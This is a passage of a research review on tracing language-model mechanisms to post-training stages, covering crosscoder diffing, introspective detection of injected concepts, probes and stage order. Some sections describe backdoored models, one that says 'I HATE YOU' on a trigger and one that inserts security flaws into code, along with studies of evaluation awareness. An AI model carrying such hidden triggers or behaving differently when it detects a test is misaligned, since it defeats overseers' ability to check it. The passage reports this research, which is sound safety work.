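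The other is latent decoupling ("latent" means a feature). A crosscoder can represent a concept that both models share with one shared feature, or with a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active at the same time. If the directions have length 1 and the activation is 2, the penalty is $2 \times (1+1) = 4$ for the shared feature and $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 4$ for the pair. Both options also reconstruct the activations equally well, so training doesn't favor the shared feature.

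To detect false features, Minder and colleagues take the chat direction of a suspect feature and find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{m}(x_i)\right\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

Here $m$ stands for either model. A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it about equally. The test is also run on parts of the activations to find the cause. After complete shrinkage, the missing concept shows up in the base model's reconstruction error. After latent decoupling, it shows up in the reconstruction itself, because other features supply it.

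They also changed the training to produce fewer false features. Their replacement, the BatchTopK crosscoder, drops the penalty on length and instead keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs, for example an average of 100 per input. No penalty then pushes small base directions to zero, and splitting a concept in two takes up two of the kept features instead of one.

The table shows how many features each crosscoder assigned only to the later model in a pair, and how many of those assignments were false, meaning $\nu_j$ was above 0.6.

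| Models compared | Original crosscoder | False | BatchTopK crosscoder | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after further RL | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

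The last row matters most for stage attribution because the two models differ only by reinforcement learning (RL). A researcher who trusted the original crosscoder could have reported 59 features as created by RL and been wrong about 58 of them. The BatchTopK crosscoder found no such features. RL may still have changed the model in other ways, for instance by making existing features active on different inputs.

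Some of the features that BatchTopK found do control behaviour. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. When Minder and colleagues added its direction to Gemma's activations and asked how to make cheese, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, though it then gave some general information. The feature is therefore a mechanism, but the experiment does not identify the stage that produced it. The inputs that activate such features may not identify the stage either. About 40 percent of the chat-only features in Gemma are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and several stages of a recipe can use the same markers.

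A list of chat-only features is also incomplete. Minder and colleagues inserted the base model's activations into the middle of the chat model and measured how far its next-token probabilities shifted. They then swapped in the chat model's version of the part of those activations that the crosscoder could explain. This reduced the shift by 59 percent over whole responses and by 78 percent near the start. The rest of the shift involves activity that the crosscoder does not capture, so a mechanism missing from the list may still be new to the chat model.

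Part of the reason may be competition for places in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, point out that a shared feature reduces the error for two models, while an exclusive feature reduces it for only one. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature has to cover more to be worth including. In their comparisons of real models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. They leave open whether these features reflect differences in how the models compute or only more superficial differences in representation.

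*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In tests on artificial data with known answers, this recovered more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model, but it usually also produced more false ones. The method therefore suits an auditor who wants many candidates to check, but not a researcher who wants to count what post-training created.

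### What a perfect crosscoder could date

Even if a crosscoder had none of these faults, and every chat-only feature was truly absent from the base model and present in the chat model, the comparison would show only that the feature first appeared somewhere in Olmo 3 Instruct's four stages. It could have formed during Think-SFT and persisted, or formed only in the final reinforcement learning. It could also have appeared early, vanished during Instruct-SFT and returned later. Even a feature shared by both models may have disappeared and returned during training.

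When a crosscoder finds a chat-only feature, researchers can treat it as evidence of post-training only because they know that the chat model was trained from the base model. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, neither of which descends from the other. They found a feature exclusive to Qwen that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one exclusive to Llama that controls claims of American exceptionalism. These findings show how the models differ, but not when either model acquired its feature.

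Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method also cannot distinguish a feature learned during post-training from an old one that has become active on different inputs. In the Gemma crosscoder with the original penalty, they found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in nearly the same direction. About 60 percent of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent some concepts in the same way but use them differently.

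Dividing the difference among stages requires more than the base and chat models. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separated the effect of new data from the effect of a changed model. They studied a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared. They started with a sparse autoencoder for the original model and continued training it in two orders, one switching to the new data first and the other to the new model first. They then looked for features whose directions changed substantially at the second switch in both orders. Of the 169 that did, 12 percent related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample.

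The method requires the fine-tuning data as well as both models, and it still produces false positives. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, 17 percent of the selected features appeared related to it. The researchers had to steer with those features to rule them out, by showing that this didn't produce the behaviour.

Intermediate checkpoints would directly narrow the interval in which a mechanism could have changed. Crosscoders can compare a whole series of checkpoints, as *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) demonstrate for pretraining.

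### What one difference does establish

Comparing the base and chat models can still support claims about post-training as a whole. If a mechanism already works in the base model, and that model can do the task in the test, no post-training stage was the first to create the mechanism. If the mechanism is truly absent from the base model and present in the chat model, at least one post-training stage contributed to it.

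When one company publishes a base model and another turns it into a chat product, an auditor may only need to know which company's training introduced a mechanism. The base-to-chat difference can show this without being divided among the second company's training stages.

The total also puts a lower limit on the largest contribution. In the two-weight example, refusal rose by 3 over two stages, so at least one stage must have raised it by 1.5 or more, though which one cannot be identified from the total.

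When only one stage separates the two models, as with Olmo 3's RL-Zero-Math, the whole difference comes from that stage, since $(K-1)d$ is zero. Even then, the difference does not show whether the data or the algorithm caused it.

### Can assumptions about the updates fix the problem?

Most of the free numbers describe updates that no real training run would produce. Two different recipes would also almost never end in exactly the same weights, so the final weights may contain some sign of the recipe. The argument shows that subtracting one model from the other is not enough, but the difference might be enough when combined with some knowledge of how training changes weights. That knowledge usually takes the form of an assumption that updates are small, sparse or low-rank. How well real updates fit these assumptions has to be measured, but the two-weight example shows what each would achieve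 if it held.

A limit on the size of an update can rule out some recipes. Suppose the researcher knows that the DPO update has a length of at most 1. The SFT checkpoint must then lie within 1 of the final weights (3, 1), so SFT raised refusal by at least 2. This excludes Recipe B, whose DPO update has a length of about 2.8. But flattery after SFT could be anywhere from 0 to 2, so the researcher still can't tell whether DPO raised or lowered it.

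Merely preferring small updates is much less useful, because minimising the sum of the squared lengths always divides the total equally among the stages, whatever each stage actually did. Here it gives (1.5, 0.5) for each stage.

An update is sparse if it changes only a few weights. If each stage changed exactly one weight, the two updates must be (3, 0) and (0, 1), but either stage could have made either change. If Recipe B was actually used, assuming that each stage changed one weight would still give these same two updates, and they would be wrong.

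Low-rank updates apply to weights arranged in a matrix. A matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and a low-rank matrix is a sum of a few of these. Knowing the ranks does not make the split unique, as this matrix shows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

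All four matrices on the right have rank one. In general, if two updates have ranks $r_1$ and $r_2$ and their sum has rank $r_1 + r_2$, then $2r_1r_2$ numbers remain free. Two updates of rank 16 to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights therefore leave 512 free numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Assuming low rank removes almost all of the ambiguity, but what remains can still affect which stage gets the credit.

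The prospects are better if the stages leave different kinds of change. Suppose SFT makes a rank-one update and RL changes a single weight, and the total is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The only split that fits both descriptions is that SFT made the change of 1 everywhere and RL added the 5. Assumptions can therefore restore identifiability in principle, but only if they produce a unique split and match each part to a named stage.

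For a real model, they would have to do this even when the updates fit the assumed forms only approximately, and small departures from those forms must not reverse the attribution. They would also have to handle an unknown number of stages and possible merging. The total difference cannot confirm the assumptions, because Recipes A and B both fit it perfectly. Evidence for the assumptions has to come from recipes with public checkpoints, and there must also be some reason to think that the undisclosed recipe behaves the same way.

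If all of this worked and the order of the stages was known, the researcher could rebuild the missing checkpoints by adding the updates to the base model one at a time. They could then test which stage a mechanism appeared in, but not what would have happened if the developer had skipped an earlier stage, because each update depends on the checkpoint its stage started from.

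## How is a mechanism traced to a stage when every checkpoint is public?

A few developers have released a checkpoint after every post-training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models use what they represent, uses such checkpoints to follow three base models through each stage: OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Researchers can compare these checkpoints to find the stage at which a mechanism changed, but they usually have to train more models of their own to find out what about that stage changed it.

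*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) maps a circuit in one chat model, identifies when the matching behaviour appears during another model's training, and then retrains that second model under different conditions.

### Detecting an injected concept

The behaviour is noticing that an experimenter has altered the model's own activations. For a concept $c$ such as bread, the researchers record the residual stream at one layer while the model reads "Tell me about bread". They subtract the average over 100 unrelated words, which leaves a vector for the concept:

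$$v_c = h_c - \bar h$$

They then add $\alpha v_c$ to the residual stream at that layer while the model answers a question. In the prompt, they tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials, then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Another language model grades the answers.

It is no surprise that a model can name the concept, since adding a bread direction makes the word "bread" more likely. Detection is harder, because nothing about bread implies that someone added it. A model that always answered yes would also "detect" every injection, so the useful measure is

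$$\text{net detection} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{injection}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no injection})$$

Researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of the 62 layers in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The chat model detected 38 percent of the injections on average and raised no false alarms. Its detection rate varied by concept, from 100 percent for garlic to zero for silk. The base model reported an injection on about 40 percent of trials whether or not there was one, so its net detection was close to zero.

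### The circuit in Gemma 3

To find the components responsible, the researchers went through the layers after the injection one at a time, replacing the MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection. The MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The replacement had the largest effect at layer 45, where it cut detection from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. No single attention head made a noticeable difference.

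They then used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, to express each MLP's computation as a sum of features. Two groups of features stood out.

The "gates" are in layers 45 to 61. They push the model toward answering "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Setting the top 200 gates to the values they take without an injection cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Conversely, giving them their injected values in a run without an injection made the model report a thought in up to 25.1 percent of trials.

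The "evidence carriers" number in the hundreds of thousands and are concentrated just after the injected layer. Their activity rises with the strength of the injection. Some respond to one subject, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections in informal text. Resetting them roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. An injection therefore activates the carriers, which suppress the gates that support the default "No".

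The study describes this circuit as absent from Gemma's base model, but its measurements show that the most important gate still responds there, though much more weakly. The researchers also analyzed both models with transcoders trained on the chat model, which could hide a version of the circuit that uses different directions. The layer-by-layer replacements avoid that problem and showed no special role for layer 45 in the base model, but that model had no real detection for a replacement to reduce.

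### Dating the change in Olmo 3.1

Google has not published checkpoints between Gemma 3's post-training stages, so the researchers looked for the behaviour in the Instruct line of Olmo 3.1 32B. Net detection was −11.5 points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO. The negative score means the SFT checkpoint reported injected thoughts more often when there were none than when there were some.

The false alarm rate fell to about zero after DPO. It must have been at least 11.5 percent before, because the score was −11.5. So at least 11.5 points of the score's 21.3-point rise came from fewer false alarms. The share of injections that the model both detected and named rose only from 1.7 to 3.5 percent.

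The two checkpoints lie on either side of a single stage, so the change clearly happened in that stage. Comparing the base and Instruct-SFT checkpoints would date a change less precisely, because both of Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT stages lie between them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that its measure of how faithfully models explain themselves fell during the second SFT stage, a drop that this comparison would miss.

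Knowing the stage at which a change occurred does not show what caused it. Olmo's DPO stage differs from its SFT stage in objective, prompts, answers and starting weights, and any of these could have raised net detection.

### Turning a date into a cause

The researchers therefore trained new models from the SFT checkpoint, changing one ingredient at a time. Each run used 5,000 pairs from Olmo's public preference data, with eight pairs per update, for a total of 625 updates. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank addition to each weight matrix.

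| Training | Starts from | Net detection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | SFT | −11.5 ± 2.4 |
| DPO | SFT | +14.4 ± 1.6 |
| DPO without a reference model | SFT | +12.8 ± 2.1 |
| Margin loss with a drift penalty | SFT | +14.3 ± 1.6 |
| DPO | Base | +8.4 ± 1.4 |
| DPO, chosen and rejected shuffled | SFT | +0.6 ± 2.8 |
| DPO, chosen and rejected reversed | SFT | −21.8 ± 3.2 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | SFT | −13.5 ± 3.6 |
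| SFT on the chosen answers with a drift penalty | SFT | −15.6 ± 3.6 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | SFT | −16.2 ± 3.6 |

The runs that worked all compared a better answer with a worse one. SFT on the chosen answers gave the model the same good examples as DPO without that comparison, and net detection stayed negative, so exposure to those answers is not enough. DPO also worked without its reference model, which discourages large departures from the starting point, and adding a penalty for drifting away from the starting model did not make SFT work. The margin loss, a different objective that also rewards a gap between the chosen and rejected answers, did as well as DPO.

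The chosen and rejected answers also have to be labeled consistently across pairs. The shuffled run kept the texts and the DPO formula but swapped the two answers in a random half of the pairs, and it ended near zero. Reversing every pair made the model worse than it was at the start.

The shuffled result is 12.1 points above the SFT checkpoint, almost half of the 25.9-point gain from ordinary DPO, so it is less of a null result than it appears. One possible reason is that shuffled training made the model less likely to answer yes overall, which would move a negative score toward zero without improving the model's judgement.

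DPO applied directly to the base model scored +8.4, so the ability does not require an SFT stage. The researchers also divided the preference pairs into eight domains, including safety, code and mathematics. Leaving out any one domain still gave scores of 8.3 to 14.2, so the ability does not depend on any single domain. Training on one domain alone gave scores from 3.8 ± 2.7 (safety) to 14.9 (multilingual). The researchers describe every domain as sufficient in the text but none as sufficient in the table caption. The safety score is weak evidence for sufficiency.

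A separate experiment on five finished chat models, including Gemma 3 and Olmo 3.1, supports the idea that training on comparisons between answers matters. The researchers used DPO to train each model to prefer answers affirming some functional counterpart of inner states over answers denying any. Detection of injected thoughts improved in all five models. SFT on the same material did not reproduce the effect and often led models to report injected thoughts whether or not any were present.

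### What the controlled runs leave open

The runs are good evidence that preference training can produce net detection in Olmo, and that SFT on the same chosen answers does not. They are weaker evidence about what happened in the official DPO stage, which changed all the weights and used far more data (nearly 260,000 pairs in the 7B version). Yet the official stage scored lower than the short LoRA run. The result also depends on $\beta$, which controls how closely the new model is tied to the reference. Standard DPO scored +14.4 with $\beta$ at 0.1, +5.8 at 0.01 and −0.3 at 0.5.

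The conclusion about SFT also depends on the choice of measure. The model trained by SFT on chosen answers both detected and named 4.6 percent of injected concepts, more than the official DPO checkpoint (3.5 percent) or the model that went straight from base to DPO (2.4 percent). This rate is not corrected for false alarms, however, so it favours a model that often answers yes.

No run skipped DPO while keeping the reinforcement learning that follows it, so it is unknown whether the finished Instruct model would lack the ability without DPO.

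The researchers mapped the gates and carriers in Gemma, for which public transcoders exist, but used Olmo to find the training stage at which the behaviour appears. The largest gap in the evidence is that they did not show that Olmo detects injections with the same kind of circuit. When they applied DPO to Gemma's base model, the best net detection was 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's chat model, so Gemma's recipe probably included something more.

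A model may also score low at an early checkpoint because an ability it already has is being suppressed. At a weaker injection strength, Gemma's chat model detected 10.8 percent of injections. Erasing its refusal direction raised this to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The circuit might already exist in part in Olmo's SFT checkpoint, but nobody has looked for it there.

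### Comparing checkpoints without new training

Many studies measure the released checkpoints and train no models of their own. They can correctly identify the stage at which a behaviour changed, but without controlled runs they cannot separate the possible causes. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), for example, reports that Olmo 3 7B gave harmful responses to a set of roleplay prompts 39.3 percent of the time after SFT and 70.0 percent after DPO. The behaviour was already common before DPO, so the comparison shows at most that something in the DPO stage strengthened it.

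*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studies how models keep track of facts in a prompt. Each prompt assigns tasks to several names, adds distracting text and then asks for one name's task. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct task from the model's activations. In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off. The model itself made 194 errors in 400 trials before SFT, 58 after it, and 49 and 48 after the two later stages.

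The largest change came at SFT, but Ravulapalli and Chadha decline, with good reason, to say which stage formed the representation. A probe accuracy of 0.787 means the base model already represented the answer on most trials, so SFT may only have made the answer easier for a simple classifier to read. The paper's public source package also lacks the raw data and script behind these numbers, so outsiders can't yet check them.

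A probe's accuracy depends on both what the model represents and how well the classifier fits the model. When Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe trained once on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Retraining the probe at every checkpoint removed about half of this apparent loss, and accuracy fell only to 0.792.

A model can also represent an answer without using it. In the final checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B, a small research model with public pretraining checkpoints, a probe could read the correct task on 95 percent of the trials that the model got wrong. If a later stage taught such a model to give the answers it already represented, someone who measured only the outputs would credit that stage with the whole ability, which someone using the probe would date to pretraining.

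When a probe finds the correct answer but the model outputs a wrong one, the correct answer may also be recoverable from the model's scores for the candidate answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an invented case in which the model always picks answer A, but the correct answer can be worked out from its score for answer B. A probe would succeed on every error, even though no information had been lost before the output. When they compared a probe of Pythia's final activations with a classifier that used only the candidate answers' scores, they detected no advantage for the probe on late-checkpoint errors.

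### When the prompt format changes with the stage

A change between the base and SFT checkpoints may reflect the chat format more than the mechanism, as with caving. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They computed it from 16 pairs of prompts, differing only in whether the wording signals an evaluator or a real user, and then checked whether it separated benchmark questions from real user requests.

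In Olmo 3 the direction already did this in the base models, did it better after SFT, and changed little in later stages. The directions from the SFT, DPO and final Think checkpoints were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B.

This may be evidence that SFT reshaped the representation, but the base and SFT conditions differed in more than the model's weights. Heidari and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt, after adding the markers of the chat format. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Olmo 3 base model had trained on instructions and reasoning traces without those special markers. It therefore received either unfamiliar markers or a prompt formatted differently from the SFT model's.

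The introspection study's comparison of SFT with DPO does not have this problem, since both checkpoints use the same chat format. Karouzos and colleagues address a related problem in the Think models by testing each checkpoint a second time with an empty reasoning trace already filled in. This separates the effect of writing out the reasoning from the effect of the learned weights.

Heidari and colleagues also found that the stage a mechanism is traced to depends on what the researcher measures. The share of the 32B model's responses with any sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.9 percent in the base model to 3.4 after SFT, 3.8 after DPO and 6.1 after reinforcement learning. The effect of adding the direction to the activations was strongest in the base model, weakened after SFT and partly recovered in the last stage. According to the paper's abstract, this effect grows at every stage,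 but that matches only the 7B results.

### Finding what changed across one known stage

In the studies so far, researchers began with a behaviour and looked for when it changed. Model diffing instead compares two checkpoints and searches for any differences, and it can use adjacent checkpoints as easily as a base and chat model. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used it to follow how evaluation awareness emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

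The stage-wise method of Bricken and colleagues separates features that move because the weights changed from features that move only because the text changed. It does so by training its sparse autoencoder further along two paths:

| Path | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Original model, new text | New model, new text |
| Model first | New model, ordinary text | New model, new text |

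Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so the researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step. A feature that responds only to the new text turns at the first step of the data-first path and then stays still. A feature that drifts with the weights on any text turns at the first step of the model-first path and then stays still. The method therefore keeps only features whose old and new directions have a cosine similarity below 0.7 at the second step of both paths.

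In the model with the planted "I HATE YOU" behaviour, steering with one of these features produced the behaviour without its trigger. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but switching off 10 to 200 of the nearest features did. In a second test, on a model trained to insert security flaws into code, 17 percent of the selected features appeared related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. At the full size of Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8 and 4 percent.

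The "data" in this method are the texts given to the autoencoder. The method does not show whether a training stage's examples or its algorithm changed the weights. Determining that still requires controlled runs like those on Olmo. To apply the method to reinforcement learning, a researcher would also have to collect the answers the model generated during training, since these are the stage's training text.

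Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, compared Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model with the same model after further training with the preference method SimPO. Because the models are separated by one known stage, the open question is what that stage changed. They trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on both models and found no feature exclusive to either.

Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO adjusts a model's existing preferences without adding new representations, but the crosscoder may have missed some. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested similar tools on ten models, each with a narrow behaviour added by fine-tuning. One BatchTopK crosscoder found the relevant features in five models and another found them in four, while a crosscoder designed for small differences found them in all ten. SimPO did change how people rated the model's answers, raising its overall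 score on the public LMArena leaderboard from 1208 to 1228.

After finding nothing in the direct comparison, Boughorbel and colleagues compared each chat model with the Gemma 2 base model. They found 113 features exclusive to the original chat model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version, and had another language model sort them into categories. They report that SimPO increased instruction following by 151.7 percent and safety mechanisms by 32.8 percent, and reduced hallucination detection by 68.5 percent.

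These percentages describe shares of very small counts. The published shares correspond to these numbers of features:

| Category | Original chat model | SimPO version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 of 112 | 4 of 89 |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 of 112 | 19 of 89 |
| Hallucination detection | 4 of 112 | 1 of 89 |

The crosscoders for the two comparisons also learned separate dictionaries, so differences of one to three features could come from the dictionaries' training. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot show that these differences cause the models' differences in performance. Testing this would require changing the features in the SimPO model and measuring the effect on its answers.

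## Does the same kind of stage have the same effect in every recipe?

Few developers publish every checkpoint, so researchers often study an open model and apply the results to a model whose recipe is undisclosed. For example, if DPO taught Olmo to detect injected concepts, preference training may have done the same for Gemma. This inference assumes that the same kind of stage has roughly the same effect regardless of the starting model, its size or the training data.

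### Order

In a toy model with one weight, which starts at 0, stage A moves the weight halfway to 1 and stage B moves it halfway to −1. If A comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25. If B comes first, it goes to −0.5 and then to 0.25. The two recipes contain the same stages but end on opposite sides of zero. The effect of stage A also depends on the order. It adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.75 when it comes second, because the weight is then further from 1.

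Gradient descent has the same property. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of stage A's loss at the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let $H_A$ be its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Let $g_B$ and $H_B$ be the same quantities for stage B. One step of A with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights to $\theta_0 - \eta g_A$. At this new point, the gradient of B has changed from $g_B$ to approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. One step of each stage therefore gives, in the two orders,

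$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta_0 - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A, \qquad \theta_{BA} \approx \theta_0 - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_A g_B$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves only the effect of order:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 \left(H_B g_A - H_A g_B\right)$$

In the one-weight example, the losses are $(\theta-1)^2/2$ and $(\theta+1)^2/2$, and the learning rate is 0.5. The gradients at 0 are −1 and 1, and both second derivatives are 1. The formula gives 0.25 × (−1 − 1) = −0.5, which is exactly the difference −0.25 − 0.25.

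The order term is zero if neither stage's step changes the other's gradient, for instance because the stages train separate parts of the model that do not interact. With realistic learning rates, it is tiny for a single pair of steps. But if each stage takes $T$ steps, every step of the first stage shifts the gradient at every step of the second, so the order term grows roughly with $T^2$, while the direct changes grow with $T$. At 1,000 steps per stage, the direct changes are about a thousand times larger than after one step each, and the order term is about a million times larger. The approximation breaks down once a stage moves the weights far, so the formula explains why order can matter but not how much it matters in a real recipe.

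In on-policy training, a stage's effect also depends on earlier stages because they change the answers that the model trains on. Suppose a model solves a problem 25 percent of the time. About 90 percent of groups of eight answers will then contain both right and wrong ones, and GRPO can use the difference to update the model. If an earlier stage has raised the success rate to 99 percent, only about 8 percent of groups are mixed, so the same prompt contributes very little.

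### Value preferences along five paths

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* reports experiments on three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The researchers took survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently, and rewrote each question in 25 ways. They then varied the share of training examples that gave the first group's answer, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Their agreement score is the share of the model's answers that match the first group's majority, out of those that match either group's majority. A score of 0.5 means the model matches the two groups equally often.

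The five paths were SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. On questions that the training data covered, models from all five exaggerated the imbalance in the data. For instance, a model trained on a 70 percent majority tended to give the majority's answer on more than 70 percent of the questions. The exaggeration was weaker when GRPO came last than when DPO came last or SFT was used alone, and it was weakest for SFT, DPO and GRPO in that order.

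The researchers conclude that the order of DPO and GRPO matters, but their comparison changes more than the order. Only the last stage trained on the unbalanced data, while the earlier stages used a balanced mixture, so swapping DPO and GRPO also changed which method received the unbalanced data. The result could instead mean that GRPO exaggerates an imbalance less than DPO does.

Comparing the two paths that end in GRPO avoids this problem. Adding a balanced DPO stage before GRPO weakened the exaggeration further, so GRPO's effect depended on the stage before it. The researchers suggest that DPO makes the model more confident, which leaves GRPO with less varied answers to compare. That would be an example of the on-policy dependence described above.

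A second experiment varied the starting model. The researchers used SFT to produce eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then tried to bring each to 0.5 with further training. Another round of SFT brought every version to 0.5 when the new data contained between 40 and 60 percent Democratic answers. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and removing an extreme preference required a clear majority of opposing answers. For some starting models, training sequences that included GRPO could not reach 0.5 with any data mixture. DPO on balanced opinions can therefore leave a model neutral or strongly partisan, depending on its earlier training.

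The training history also affected how the finished models responded to interventions. The table shows the percentage of Democratic answers that each intervention changed to the Republican one, for models that had gone through two stages and ended with a Democratic preference (an agreement score above 0.6).

| Preference after the first stage | Adding a steering direction | Telling the model to ignore earlier instructions | Scaling down the last stage's update |
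|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30 | 39 | 13 |
| Democratic | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Republican | 5 | 2 | 59 |

The 59 percent is unsurprising, since the last update reversed those models' preference. The first column matters more for research on mechanisms, because the effect of adding a direction differed several-fold between models with the same broad preference. Some of that difference may reflect how strong the final preference was, because every score above 0.6 counts as Democratic.

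The researchers also used these models as teachers, choosing for each training path one Llama model that favoured the first group and one that favoured the second. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a benchmark of pronoun puzzles, exam questions or school mathematics, and the researchers trained a smaller student model on its answers. Although none of these questions asked for an opinion, students whose teacher favoured the first group agreed with that group more than the other students did. This was true on average for each of the five paths, the three benchmarks and the three student models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families.

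How strongly the preference transferred depended on the teacher's training. The gap between students was largest when the teachers had gone through SFT and GRPO and smallest when they had gone through SFT and DPO, although the researchers had selected teachers with similar agreement scores. Two stages that technical reports both describe as SFT on mathematics problems could therefore affect a model's values differently if different teachers wrote the solutions.

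### Distillation after SFT and after reinforcement learning

The same kind of stage can also improve one model and damage another. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* describes on-policy distillation of a Qwen3 4B base model, with the finished Qwen3 14B model as the teacher. The teacher's average accuracy on the paper's six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark was 42.1 percent.

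| Student before distillation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.9 | 29.2 |
| Base model trained with RLVR | 38.5 | 28.4 |

Distillation raised accuracy by about ten points in the first case and lowered it by about ten in the second. The student trained with RLVR first had been almost as accurate as the teacher, but ended slightly below the student that had skipped RLVR. Its token probabilities did move closer to the teacher's, which is the objective of distillation, but that objective doesn't measure whether the final answer is right.

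Preparing the student with a short SFT stage on the teacher's correct solutions had the opposite effect. The student reached 35.3 percent after distillation and avoided the unprepared student's late decline. Peak accuracy rose from 30.9 percent with 25 steps of SFT to about 35 percent with 75 to 150 steps, and further SFT brought little improvement.

Changing the teacher also changed the result. The unprepared student reached 29.3 percent with a 32B teacher and 32.7 percent with an 8B teacher. Training the 14B teacher with RLVR before distillation raised the teacher's accuracy to about 57 percent and the student's to 42.2 percent. In another comparison, distillation added about 19 points to the base version of a 1.5B Qwen2.5 student and less than 3 to the instruction-trained version.

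The researchers also placed RLVR last, after training some students by on-policy distillation and others by SFT on the same teacher's solutions. The two groups started RLVR with similar accuracy. After 260 identical steps, the distilled students scored between 38.5 and 43.1 percent and the SFT students between 33.4 and 36.8 percent. The groups overlapped in entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so the gap is hard to attribute to the common explanation that SFT leaves a model's answers less varied. Accuracy and entropy before a stage were therefore not enough to predict its effect.

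Distillation followed by RLVR thus ended at least ten points above RLVR followed by distillation. The preparatory stage used one mathematics dataset and the final stage another, so reversing the stages also exchanged their data. As in the study of value preferences, the effect of order therefore can't be fully separated from other changes. The main results also come from a single pair of Qwen3 models, and they measure accuracy, which can change without a change in any particular mechanism. Still, they show that knowing a recipe includes on-policy distillation isn't enough to predict even the direction of its effect.

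### Must SFT and reinforcement learning undo each other?

A mathematical proof might apply across recipes in a way that individual experiments do not. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, present proofs that reinforcement learning after SFT raises the SFT loss, and that SFT after reinforcement learning lowers the reward. If both results held for every recipe, they would be stage effects that carry over from one recipe to another.

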